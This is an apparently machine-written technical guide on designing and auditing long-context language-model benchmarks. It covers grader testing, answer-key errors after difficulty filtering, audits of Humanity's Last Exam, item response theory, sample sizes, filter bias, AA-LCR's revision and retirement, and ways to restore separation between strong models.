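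The harbor question, about who ran the north warehouse on the day the *Marigold* docked, has a similar weakness because the ship may have docked dozens of times in twelve years. The question needs to identify the visit, for example by its cargo. "Ran" could also be ambiguous if a notice puts Ferris in charge from 10 June but a letter shows Dunn still giving the orders a week later.

To find questions with more than one defensible answer, the builder can give a model the full input and an alternative answer, and ask for the passages that best support it. The annual-report question needs only three such requests, for 2021, 2022 and 2024. When the possible answers are open-ended, the builder can try the wrong answers that strong models give most often. A person then has to read the passages, because a model asked to defend an answer will usually produce some argument for it. If a program generated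 the text, a solver can often check for other answers by listing every one that fits the rules, as *HyperLogic* does for puzzles that ask whether a solution is unique.

#### Dropping questions that fail in long inputs

It is tempting to automate this search by adding documents and dropping any question that a model then gets wrong. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping*, include such a rule among the four filters for DeepReasonQA, a set of training questions about Wikipedia documents of up to 288,000 tokens:

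- *Alignment:* One model writes the question and answer, another answers the question, and a third compares the answers.
- *Knowledge:* The researchers drop questions that a model can answer without the documents.
- *Answer length:* They keep only answers of fewer than 20 words, which are easier to verify.
- *Robustness:* They drop questions on which irrelevant documents easily throw a model off.

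The robustness rule makes some sense for training data, because a model can learn the wrong thing from an unreliable question. In a benchmark, it also removes questions that are hard because the input is long, which are the ones the builder wants. Suppose a model can answer 1,000 items from the evidence alone. In 30 of them, the added documents support a second answer, and the model always gives that answer. The model also fails 20% of the other 970 because of the length. The rule drops 224 items, of which only 30 (13%) are faulty. The model can already solve the remaining 776 at full length.

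When a model fails an item at full length, the builder should inspect the item rather than drop it automatically. If the wrong response relies on a passage from the added documents, a person can judge whether that passage supports the response or is only a distractor. If no passage supports the response, the item can stay.

### Testing the grader

Even with a correct answer key, scores will be wrong if the grader misreads the responses. For example, a simple program might take the last year in a response as the answer, and so record 2022 for "Harbor Solutions first came out ahead in 2023, after trailing in 2022." Asking models to put the final answer on a separate line avoids most such errors.

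Many benchmarks use a model as the grader because correct answers can differ in wording. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions with short answers, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) present in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam's grader was o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. It was instructed to judge only whether the response matches the key, with a small margin for numerical answers, and not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This keeps the grader's own mistakes on the subject out of the scores, but it also prevents the grader from reporting a wrong key.

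To test a grader, the builder marks a sample of responses by hand and compares the marks. The sample should include difficult cases, such as a correct answer in an unusual format, an answer that names two years, or a correct answer followed by a contradiction. Suppose a person finds that 100 responses are correct and 100 are wrong, and the grader rejects 8 of the correct ones and accepts 2 of the wrong ones. If a model's true score is *t*, the grader reports

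0.92*t* + 0.02(1 − *t*).

If a grader rejects 8% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, a model that deserves 80% gets 74% and one that deserves 40% gets 38%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 36. The builder can use these error rates to estimate the true scores, but only if the rates are the same for every model. If the grader rejects 8% of one model's correct answers because of their format and none of another's, two models that both deserve 80% will get 74% and 80.4%. The hand-marked sample used to measure the rates should therefore include responses from every model on the leaderboard. It should also be fairly large, since 8 errors in 100 are consistent with a true rate between 4% and 15%.

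Model graders do much worse when an answer requires judgement. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, two audiologists and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 50 responses. Agreement was measured by weighted kappa, which counts large differences in grade more heavily than small ones. The audiologists agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.85, but the model's kappa with their consensus was only 0.31 (interval 0.03 to 0.55). In a larger sample of 80 responses to questions involving images, the model found 19 of the 26 critical errors the experts had identified, but also reported 34 that they had not.

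Checking whether an answer matches "2023" is much easier than judging clinical advice, so the grader for the annual-report question should do far better. This is a good reason to ask long-context questions with short answers where possible. Even established benchmarks can need grading fixes after release. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that more robust grading had slightly raised scores on its index of model performance, while the rankings stayed largely the same.

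### Checking the keys again after a difficulty filter

A *difficulty filter* keeps or drops items based on whether chosen models answer them correctly. To keep the benchmark hard, builders often drop items that a strong model solves. But if an item's answer key is wrong, the model's correct answer is marked wrong, so the filter keeps nearly all the items with wrong answer keys while removing most of the sound ones.

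Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate items have wrong answer keys, and the filter model's answer matches a wrong key 5% of the time. If the filter drops items when the model's answer matches the key, it keeps an average of 47.5 of the 50 items with wrong keys. The number of correctly keyed items it keeps depends on how good the model is.

| Sound items the filter model solves | Sound items kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of kept items with wrong keys |
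|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 285 | 47.5 | 14% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 47.5 | 83% |

With the 95% model, half of the "hard" items are not hard at all, and a perfect model would score little more than 50% on them. The general formula is

share = *e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)],

where *e* is the share of wrong keys before filtering, *m* is the probability that the filter model matches a wrong key, and *s* is the share of sound items it solves. A much cleaner set of candidates helps but doesn't solve the problem. If only 1% of the keys are wrong at the start, 16% of the items that the 95% model fails have wrong keys.

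The problem therefore gets worse as models improve, even if question writers stay just as careful. LongBench Pro's challenge rule is a filter of this kind, so the benchmark especially needs its separate answer review.

The most expensive checks should come after the filter, when fewer items remain. With the 95% model, only 95 of the 1,000 items are left. A reviewer who finds 80% of the wrong keys and never rejects a sound item would still leave 9.5 wrong keys among 57 items, or 17%, so one review is not enough for items that a strong model failed. A second, equally good reviewer whose misses are independent of the first's would reduce the share of wrong keys to about 4%.

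A builder who uses the evidence-only test as a filter keeps only the items where a model's answer from the evidence matches the key. This removes most wrong keys. A wrong key survives only when the model makes the same mistake, which is quite likely if a similar model wrote the key.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how wrong answer keys can collect in a filtered benchmark. Its questions are short, but it selected them for difficulty, as many long-context benchmarks do. Before submission, it tested each question on models including GPT-4o and o1. A free-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. Reviewers were not expected to verify each solution in full.

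FutureHouse, a research lab outside the project, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It found that about 29% had answers that were misleading or contradicted by published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller, checked set of questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

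The builders' own estimates are lower. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from leading US universities solved the questions in full. After the first audit, the builders removed or revised questions with similar faults. After the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions put disagreement at about 18%. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which is close to FutureHouse's 29%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting an error.

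The builders argue for having several reviewers and letting the question's author reply to them, because one expert sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer. But a question that has to be defended this way may still be unsuitable for a benchmark if its wording doesn't tell a solver what to assume.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. Experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately, and several models tried each question eight times to reveal disagreements with the key. They found that 668 questions needed no change. For questions that looked repairable in five sciences, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and other experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The researchers could not settle the answers to the remaining 689, which they put in a separate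 group.

| Audit | Questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Builders' second audit | Sample of 200 | Experts disagree with 15.4% |
| Builders' subject review | Biology, chemistry and health | 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | 668 unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |

One revised question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question is what share of tokens the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The old answer key had less than 1, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The theoretical answer is exactly 1, which a well-informed model would give.

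Counting all 1,143 revisions overstates the number of wrong answer keys, because many changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The published scores give a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer changed and about 10 points on the whole set. If all of the gain came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 24% and 29%. Some of these changes only fixed notation, so the share of wrong keys is lower, unless many of the unresolved questions also have wrong keys.

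After the corrections, the revised questions were easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on them and 43% on the whole set, and the other six models also did better on them. The calculation for difficulty filters predicts this, since many of these questions probably passed the filter only because their answer keys were wrong. Another possible reason is that Zhai and colleagues let models suggest some of the corrections, which may have biased the new keys toward answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decision.

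A low error rate among the original submissions could have produced all of this. If each of the 70,000 attempts had been a separate question, the filter would have kept 19% of them. Wrong answer keys in only about 3% of submissions could then have been enough to give 15% of the surviving questions wrong keys, and about 5% could have been enough to give 25% wrong keys. These figures are rough because contributors could revise and resubmit questions, and the later human review removed many more.

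Correcting the answer keys raised all seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points on the full set but left their order essentially unchanged. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 narrowed from 7.1 points to 4.9. A benchmark with many wrong keys may still rank models correctly when they are far apart, but it understates how good they all are and makes close comparisons unreliable.

Later users have moved to smaller question sets. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes HLE-Diamond in the current version of the company's index and lists the original Humanity's Last Exam as a legacy evaluation. Published scores need to be labeled with the question set used, since GPT-5.2 scores 33% on the original and 43% on HLE-Verified.

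## Setting difficulty to separate strong models

Once the answer keys are right, the builder needs to know whether the questions distinguish between models. Suppose two models answer the same 100 items and score 80% and 74%. Both solve 70 items and both fail 16. The first model alone solves 10, and the second alone solves 4. Only those 14 items help show which model is better, although the other 86 took just as much work to write and check.

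Items that every model solves or every model fails don't help rank the models. Jain and Velingker's string search separated three strong models well until scattered near-misses brought all their scores close to zero. So a builder should aim for items that some of the ranked models solve and others don't.

### How much an item reveals

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that test makers developed for exams, puts test takers and questions on one scale. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model with ability *θ* solves an item is

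*P*(*θ*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

An item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving it. Its discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance of solving it rises with ability. With a discrimination of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

The item's information function measures how much one answer helps to pin down a model's ability:

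*I*(*θ*) = *a*² *P*(*θ*) (1 − *P*(*θ*)).

An item gives the most information when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly, and less as the outcome becomes more predictable. The table shows this for an item with a discrimination of 1.

| Model's ability minus item's difficulty | Chance of solving the item | Information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100% |
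| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 18% |

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred such items give a standard error of 0.20 for a model at their difficulty and 0.47 for a model three units above it. Measuring the stronger model as precisely as the weaker one would take about 550 items.

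Items with higher discrimination are more useful, but only for models near the items' difficulty. For a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as an item with a discrimination of 1. For a model three units above that difficulty, it gives only about a fifth as much as the item with a discrimination of 1. A benchmark meant to last therefore needs items across a range of difficulties, including some that today's best models rarely solve.

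Estimating *a* and *b* for each item requires answers from more models than most builders can test. The formula also assumes a single ability, which is doubtful for long-context tasks. In LEAPS, for example, scores on the cup game had little relation to scores on the other datasets. A simpler check is to split the tested models into those that solved an item and those that failed it, and compare how the two groups did on all the other items. If the solvers did much better, the item discriminates well. If they did worse, someone should check the answer key, since a wrong key produces this pattern.

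### How many items a ranking needs

If a model scores *p* on *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A score of 80% on 100 items has a margin of error of about 8 points. In *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), Subquadratic, which sells long-context models, reports that its newest one scores 68% on the 503 items of LongBench v2. That score has a margin of about 4 points, so the model's true level could be anywhere from 64% to 72%.

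Comparing two models on the same items requires a different calculation, because items that both solved or both missed don't affect the gap between their scores. The sign test uses only the items that one model solved and the other didn't. In the example at the start of this section there are 14 of these, split 10 to 4. If the models were equally good, each of the 14 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen 18% of the time (*p* = 0.18). So the six-point gap on 100 items does not reliably separate the two models.

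With 200 items and the same pattern, the split would be 20 to 8 and *p* would fall to 0.04. But that split is only the average result, and an actual sample could show a smaller gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the benchmark needs about 300 items.

These margins are also too small if several questions are about the same documents. AA-LCR, the multi-document benchmark from Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions about 30 sets of documents, or about three per set. If a model's results on questions about the same set have a correlation of 0.2, the margin for a model that scores 80% grows from 8 points to about 9.5. Asking each question several times reduces the effect of variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from having only 100 questions.

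### When a benchmark is too hard

LongBench v2 is too hard to measure small models well. In *SWAA*, a paper on adapting models to a form of attention that takes less compute, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, scored 35% on the 311 questions with inputs under 128,000 tokens. Random guessing would score 25%. If the model guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, it worked out the answers to only about 13% of the questions.

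In the same experiments, the researchers restricted the model's attention to the previous 8,000 tokens, which largely cut it off from the rest of the input. Its score on a hard version of the needle test fell from 92.8% to zero. On LongMemEval, which asks open-ended questions about long chat histories, its score fell from 62.0% to 19.8%. The LongBench v2 score had little room to fall, dropping only from 35.2% to 22.1%, because a model that has barely read the text still gets about a quarter of the questions right. The researchers therefore based most of their conclusions on LongMemEval.

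Guessing can be added to the item response formula. With a guess rate of *c*, the probability of a correct answer becomes *P*꜀ = *c* + (1 − *c*)*P*, and the information becomes

*I* = *a*² *P*² (1 − *P*꜀) / *P*꜀.

Qwen3-4B works out 13% of the answers. For a model like this, offering four answer options reduces the information from each question to 29% of what it would be if guessing were impossible. For a model that works out 90% of the answers, the figure is 73%. A builder who wants to rank small models needs easier questions and gains a lot by dropping the options. For strong models, the difficulty of the questions matters much more than the options.

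Bai and colleagues designed LongBench v2 to be hard for the strongest models of 2024, and with 503 questions it still separates larger models whose abilities differ widely. But no single set of questions can measure a four-billion-parameter model and the best commercial models equally well.

### Filters penalize the models that did the filtering

Builders often filter out questions that are too easy for a chosen set of models, as in LongBench v2 and LongBench Pro. This lets wrong answer keys accumulate, and it lowers the scores of the models used in the filter more than other models' scores.

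Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate items. Both solve 480 of these, so each solves 120 that the other fails. The table shows their scores under four filters. Each filter removes the 600 items that its filter model solves, leaving 400. For simplicity, the example assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same item.

| Filter | Score of model A | Score of model B |
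|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Drop the items that A solves | 0% | 30% |
| Drop the items that an older model from A's developer solves (530 in common with A, 480 with B) | 17.5% | 30% |
| Drop the items that an unrelated model solves (480 in common with each) | 30% | 30% |

Real models' answers vary from one try to the next, so A would score a little above zero in the second row, but the ranking would still be badly wrong. As the third row shows, leaving the filter model out of the ranking does not help much if its close relatives stay in, since models from one developer tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

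Artificial Analysis discourages direct comparisons on Humanity's Last Exam between the models that filtered its questions, such as GPT-4o and o1, and other models. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* passes on a similar warning about HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical conversations that OpenAI chose partly because they were hard for its own models. On LongBench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 came first and second even though they were among the five filter models, so their true lead over models outside the filter is probably larger than the measured one.

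It is best to filter questions with several models from different developers and leave those models and their relatives out of the ranking. If that would exclude too many models, the builder can at least filter with ones that no longer need to be ranked. For AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis let its question writers test their drafts only on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. It chose these models, which were well behind the best of 2025, to avoid selecting questions against any leading model. However, testing on weak models doesn't show which questions strong models find easy, so a benchmark built this way may saturate sooner.

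A builder who generates items by program can choose the generator's settings instead of filtering individual items. The builder can test several lengths or numbers of steps on a few models that the benchmark will not rank, then keep the settings at which their scores spread out. All items at those settings stay in the benchmark, whichever models solved them.

### AA-LCR from release to retirement

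Artificial Analysis (2025) released AA-LCR, a benchmark of 100 questions. Each question comes with about 100,000 tokens of documents, such as company reports, and requires facts from more than one of them. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 69%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 with 68% and a version of Qwen3 235B with 67%. The lowest score was 14%. The benchmark easily separated strong models from weak ones, but 100 questions were too few to rank the top three reliably.

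More than a dozen undergraduates wrote or checked the questions, and individual human testers got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt. For every question, at least one tester found the correct answer. When Artificial Analysis showed testers the official answers, they mostly agreed with them.

A year later the company corrected 16 of the 100 answer keys for what Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as errors and ambiguities. The revised version, 1.1, also adds a system prompt that clarifies the grading instructions. The testers may have missed these faults because they could see the official answers when they agreed with them.

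| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Release. Best score 69% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna replaces a version of Qwen3 235B as the grader |
| September 2026 | Version 1.1 corrects 16 answer keys and adds a grading prompt. Its weight in the index is 5% |
| October 2026 | The benchmark leaves the index |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 now has the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, at 88.7%. Step 5 Preview has 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 86.3%. The company warns against comparing these scores directly with those from the original version, which had 16 faulty answer keys. If every faulty key had rejected a correct answer, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored only 84%. Some of the rise from 69% to 88.7% therefore comes from better keys. A builder who revises a benchmark can measure how much the revision changes scores by running a few older models on both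 versions.

The leading scores are now too close to rank. The published percentages are consistent with three attempts at each question, which would put Kimi K3 one correct answer out of 300 ahead of Step 5 Preview. Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks and sells expert-written training data, ran version 1.1 with four attempts per question and a different grader, and gave Kimi K3 84.3%. The two testers' scores for Kimi K3 on the same questions differ by 4.4 points, more than the 3.2 points between first and fifth place on Mercor's list.

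Similarly, Subquadratic's table gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 almost the same score on AA-LCR, 82.2% and 81.8%, though they are 11 points apart on a coding benchmark. The two models may read 100,000 tokens equally well, or the remaining questions may be too few or too flawed to show a difference.

Item response theory gives a rough idea of how much less informative AA-LCR has become as models have improved. If all its items had the same difficulty and discrimination, each would give 85% of its maximum information about a model scoring 69%, but 40% about a model scoring 88.7%. Its 100 questions would then give as much information about the stronger model as 40 questions matched to that model's ability.

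Artificial Analysis did not give a reason in its changelog for removing AA-LCR. A month earlier, the company had dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because it was saturated. In June 2026 it had also replaced two other tests with harder ones that "better separate frontier models" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Saturation is the most likely reason for removing AA-LCR too. Another may be that anyone can download its questions, and the company was giving more weight to private questions at the time.

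### Mercor's 89 extra questions

Mercor wrote 89 new questions to extend AA-LCR. Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended* had a top score of 74.4% when the top score in Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)*, which covers the 100 public questions, was 82.8%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now has top scores of 79.5% on the extended set and 87.5% on the public one. Those two scores come from different models, so it is better to compare each model's own scores on the two sets. Four of the five leading models on the extended set have both scores.

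| Model | Public questions | Extended set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 79.5 | −5.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 78.0 | 76.8 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3 | 74.4 | −8.9 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 83.0 | 74.4 | −8.6 |

Mercor doesn't specify whether the extended score covers only the 89 new questions or all 189, but it probably covers only the new ones. With four attempts each, 89 questions give 356 answers, and 265 correct answers make 74.4%. All 189 questions would give 756 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 756 rounds to 74.4%.

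One possible explanation for the gap is leakage. The public questions have been online since August 2025, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. Training on imitations, as the K2 Team did when it modeled its training questions on AA-LCR, would have a similar effect if the imitations resemble the public questions more than Mercor's do. The gap also varies between models, which would happen if some had trained on more of the public questions than others.

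But the new questions may be harder, and Mercor does not describe how it wrote them or whether it matched their difficulty to the originals. On its other extended benchmarks, scores have been both much higher and much lower than on the public versions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 44.9% on the public version of Humanity's Last Exam and 70.7% on Mercor's extension, a rise that leakage cannot explain. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.4% on the public version of BrowseComp, a test of web research, and 67.7% on the extension. Faulty answer keys are a third possible explanation. If the new set has as many as AA-LCR had before its revision, they alone could account for a gap of this size.

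Chance could also explain the difference. The margin of error for the difference between scores on two separate sets of about 100 questions is around 12 points with one attempt per question, and somewhat less with four. All four models did worse, but this is weak evidence against chance because they answered the same 89 questions. The four were also listed because they did well on the extended set, so the gap for other models may be larger.

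The scores don't show that the public questions have leaked. The most useful further test would be to run models whose training ended before August 2025, such as o3, on both sets, since they could not have seen either. If they also score about six points lower on the new questions, the new questions are harder or have worse answer keys. If they score the same on both sets while newer models score lower on the new one, leakage becomes the best explanation. The test would need several older models, given the margins. Asking newer models the public questions without the documents would also reveal any answers they have memorized.

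### Ways to restore separation

The quickest way to spread out scores is to drop the items that everyone solves. CritPt, a set of 70 physics problems, has a "hard subset" of 40 that leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. Suppose two of the seven solve 60 and 55 of the 70, or 86% and 79%. On the hard subset they score 30 and 25 out of 40, or 75% and 63%. The gap grows from 7 points to 12.5, but it is still the same five problems, and the sign test gives the same result. Dropping items makes a chart easier to read and saves money, but it adds no evidence. It can also slightly favor a model outside the seven that would have failed one of the 30.

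#### New questions every year

A builder can replace old items with new ones generated from recent documents. *SCALAR* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) does this with research papers. A program hides a citation in a paper accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, and the model has to pick the cited work from four candidates in the paper's reference list. The original citation provides the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key. The benchmark avoids citations that list several works together, because more than one candidate could fit. Each year's papers yield 600 questions, most with 60,000 to 80,000 tokens of input.

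The questions have three difficulty levels. At the easy level, the text names the method or dataset it is citing. At the medium level, it only describes the cited work. The hard level keeps these descriptions, but the wrong candidates come from citations in the same section, and each candidate's title, abstract, introduction and conclusion are removed.

Using recent papers limits memorization. When given the text up to a hidden citation, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o named the cited author in their next 20 tokens much less often for papers from 2025 than for earlier ones.

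Regenerating the questions from newer papers didn't make them harder. GPT-5 averaged 96% on the multiple-choice questions from 2024 papers and 95% on those from 2025, with at least 92% at every level. The older GPT-4o averaged 72%, so the questions still separated models of different generations. They no longer separated the best models, and regenerating them from next year's papers will not change that.

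A low top score doesn't by itself show that a benchmark separates strong models. In SCALAR's harder task, the model must match a paper's four hidden citations with four candidates. No model exceeded 50%, but GPT-5 averaged 39% and GPT-4o 37%, so the task barely distinguished two models that were 24 points apart on the multiple-choice version. Three Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B scored 22% to 25%, about what random matching would give, and two Phi-3 models from Microsoft scored only 12% and 18%. The three difficulty levels didn't work as intended here either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35% on the easy 2025 questions and 48% on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues report human scores only for the multiple-choice version, so it is unclear whether the matching task is solvable.

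#### Longer inputs, deeper questions or stricter grading

Additional reasoning steps or closer distractors are likely to separate strong models better than longer text, as long as the questions don't become so hard that every model fails. In a test of 50 SCALAR questions per setting, GPT-4o mini scored 86% when given one section of the paper and short summaries of the candidates, and 80% when given the full text of everything. Its score fell further, from 82% to 56%, when citations only described the cited work instead of naming it. Length mattered more for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 88% to 42% with the full texts.

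Stricter grading is another option. The Artificial Analysis index now includes GDP.pdf, a benchmark that Surge AI built from long professional documents. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets all of about 13 criteria. In September 2026 the best score was 33.2%, from GPT-6 Astra. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would score about the same.

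*MLCR-AA*, a medical test outside Artificial Analysis' main index, is the company's closest single-field successor to AA-LCR. Its inputs are invented but realistic medical records of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, and Wisedocs designed its questions around the work of insurance claims staff. Artificial Analysis uses 60 private questions from the two hardest of six levels, with three attempts at each. Three models judge each response, which passes if most of them find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record.

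The best pass rate is 43.9%, from Claude Fable 5.2, even though the records are shorter than AA-LCR's documents. Most failures seem to come from requiring responses to be both complete and free of contradictions. GPT-6.2 Sol avoids contradictions in 98.9% of its responses, but since no model passes more than 43.9%, over half of its responses must leave something out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest share of complete responses, at 64.8%, but passes only 41.7%, so roughly a quarter of its responses are complete but contain an error.

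Here too, the top scores are well below the maximum but too imprecise to separate the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 79 passes to 75 out of 180, a gap of about 2 percentage points. With only 60 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to 13 points. Strict grading also relies more heavily on the judges, who must decide whether a long answer is missing anything.

#### Private questions

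Keeping questions private prevents developers from training on them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled to 40% the share of its index that comes from tests with private questions or answers, and it soon raised the share to 45%. Benchmarks differ in how much they keep private. CritPt publishes its problems but keeps the solutions on a grading server, whereas MLCR-AA keeps its 60 test questions private and has a separate public set of the same kind.

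Keeping a saturated benchmark private doesn't make it harder. It also prevents outsiders from finding faulty answer keys, and AA-LCR needed 16 corrections even after human testing. Running a private benchmark on a commercial model sends the questions to the developer's servers, so the benchmark becomes less private with use unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions.

A builder can get most of the benefit of both public and private questions by writing them all the same way and publishing a random half. Because the halves differ only by chance, a model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. Mercor's comparison can't show this because its 89 questions were not a random half of a larger set. With 150 questions in each half, a gap of about ten points is large enough to notice.

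#### Credit only for consistent answers

Some benchmarks give credit only if a model answers correctly on every attempt. VIALS-AA, in which models interpret scientific images, counts a task as solved only if all three attempts are correct. A builder can also require correct answers to close variants of each question.

Requiring a model to answer each question correctly several times widens the score gap between strong models, but it also increases the noise. Suppose one model is right 96% of the time on every question and another is right 92% of the time. The first gets all three of three tries right on 88% of questions and the second on 78%, so a 4-point gap becomes a 10-point gap. On 100 questions, the wider gap is 2.0 times its standard error, compared with 2.1 times for the gap found by averaging the three tries. Requiring consistency therefore separates these two models no better than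 averaging the same answers.

The close variants, by contrast, work like additional questions. For the annual-report item, a builder could change the sales figures so that the answer is 2022, swap the names of two units, or ask which unit was behind instead of ahead. A model that answers "2023" to every version hasn't read the tables. Giving credit only when every version is answered correctly also reduces the guess rate. With four possible years and three versions with independent answers, blind guessing succeeds once in 64 tries instead of once in four.

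Consistent credit is also the better measure for someone who relies on each answer without checking it, such as a clerk using a model to process claims. For ranking models, the builder should also publish the average, and spend any remaining budget on new questions before a fourth attempt at the old ones.
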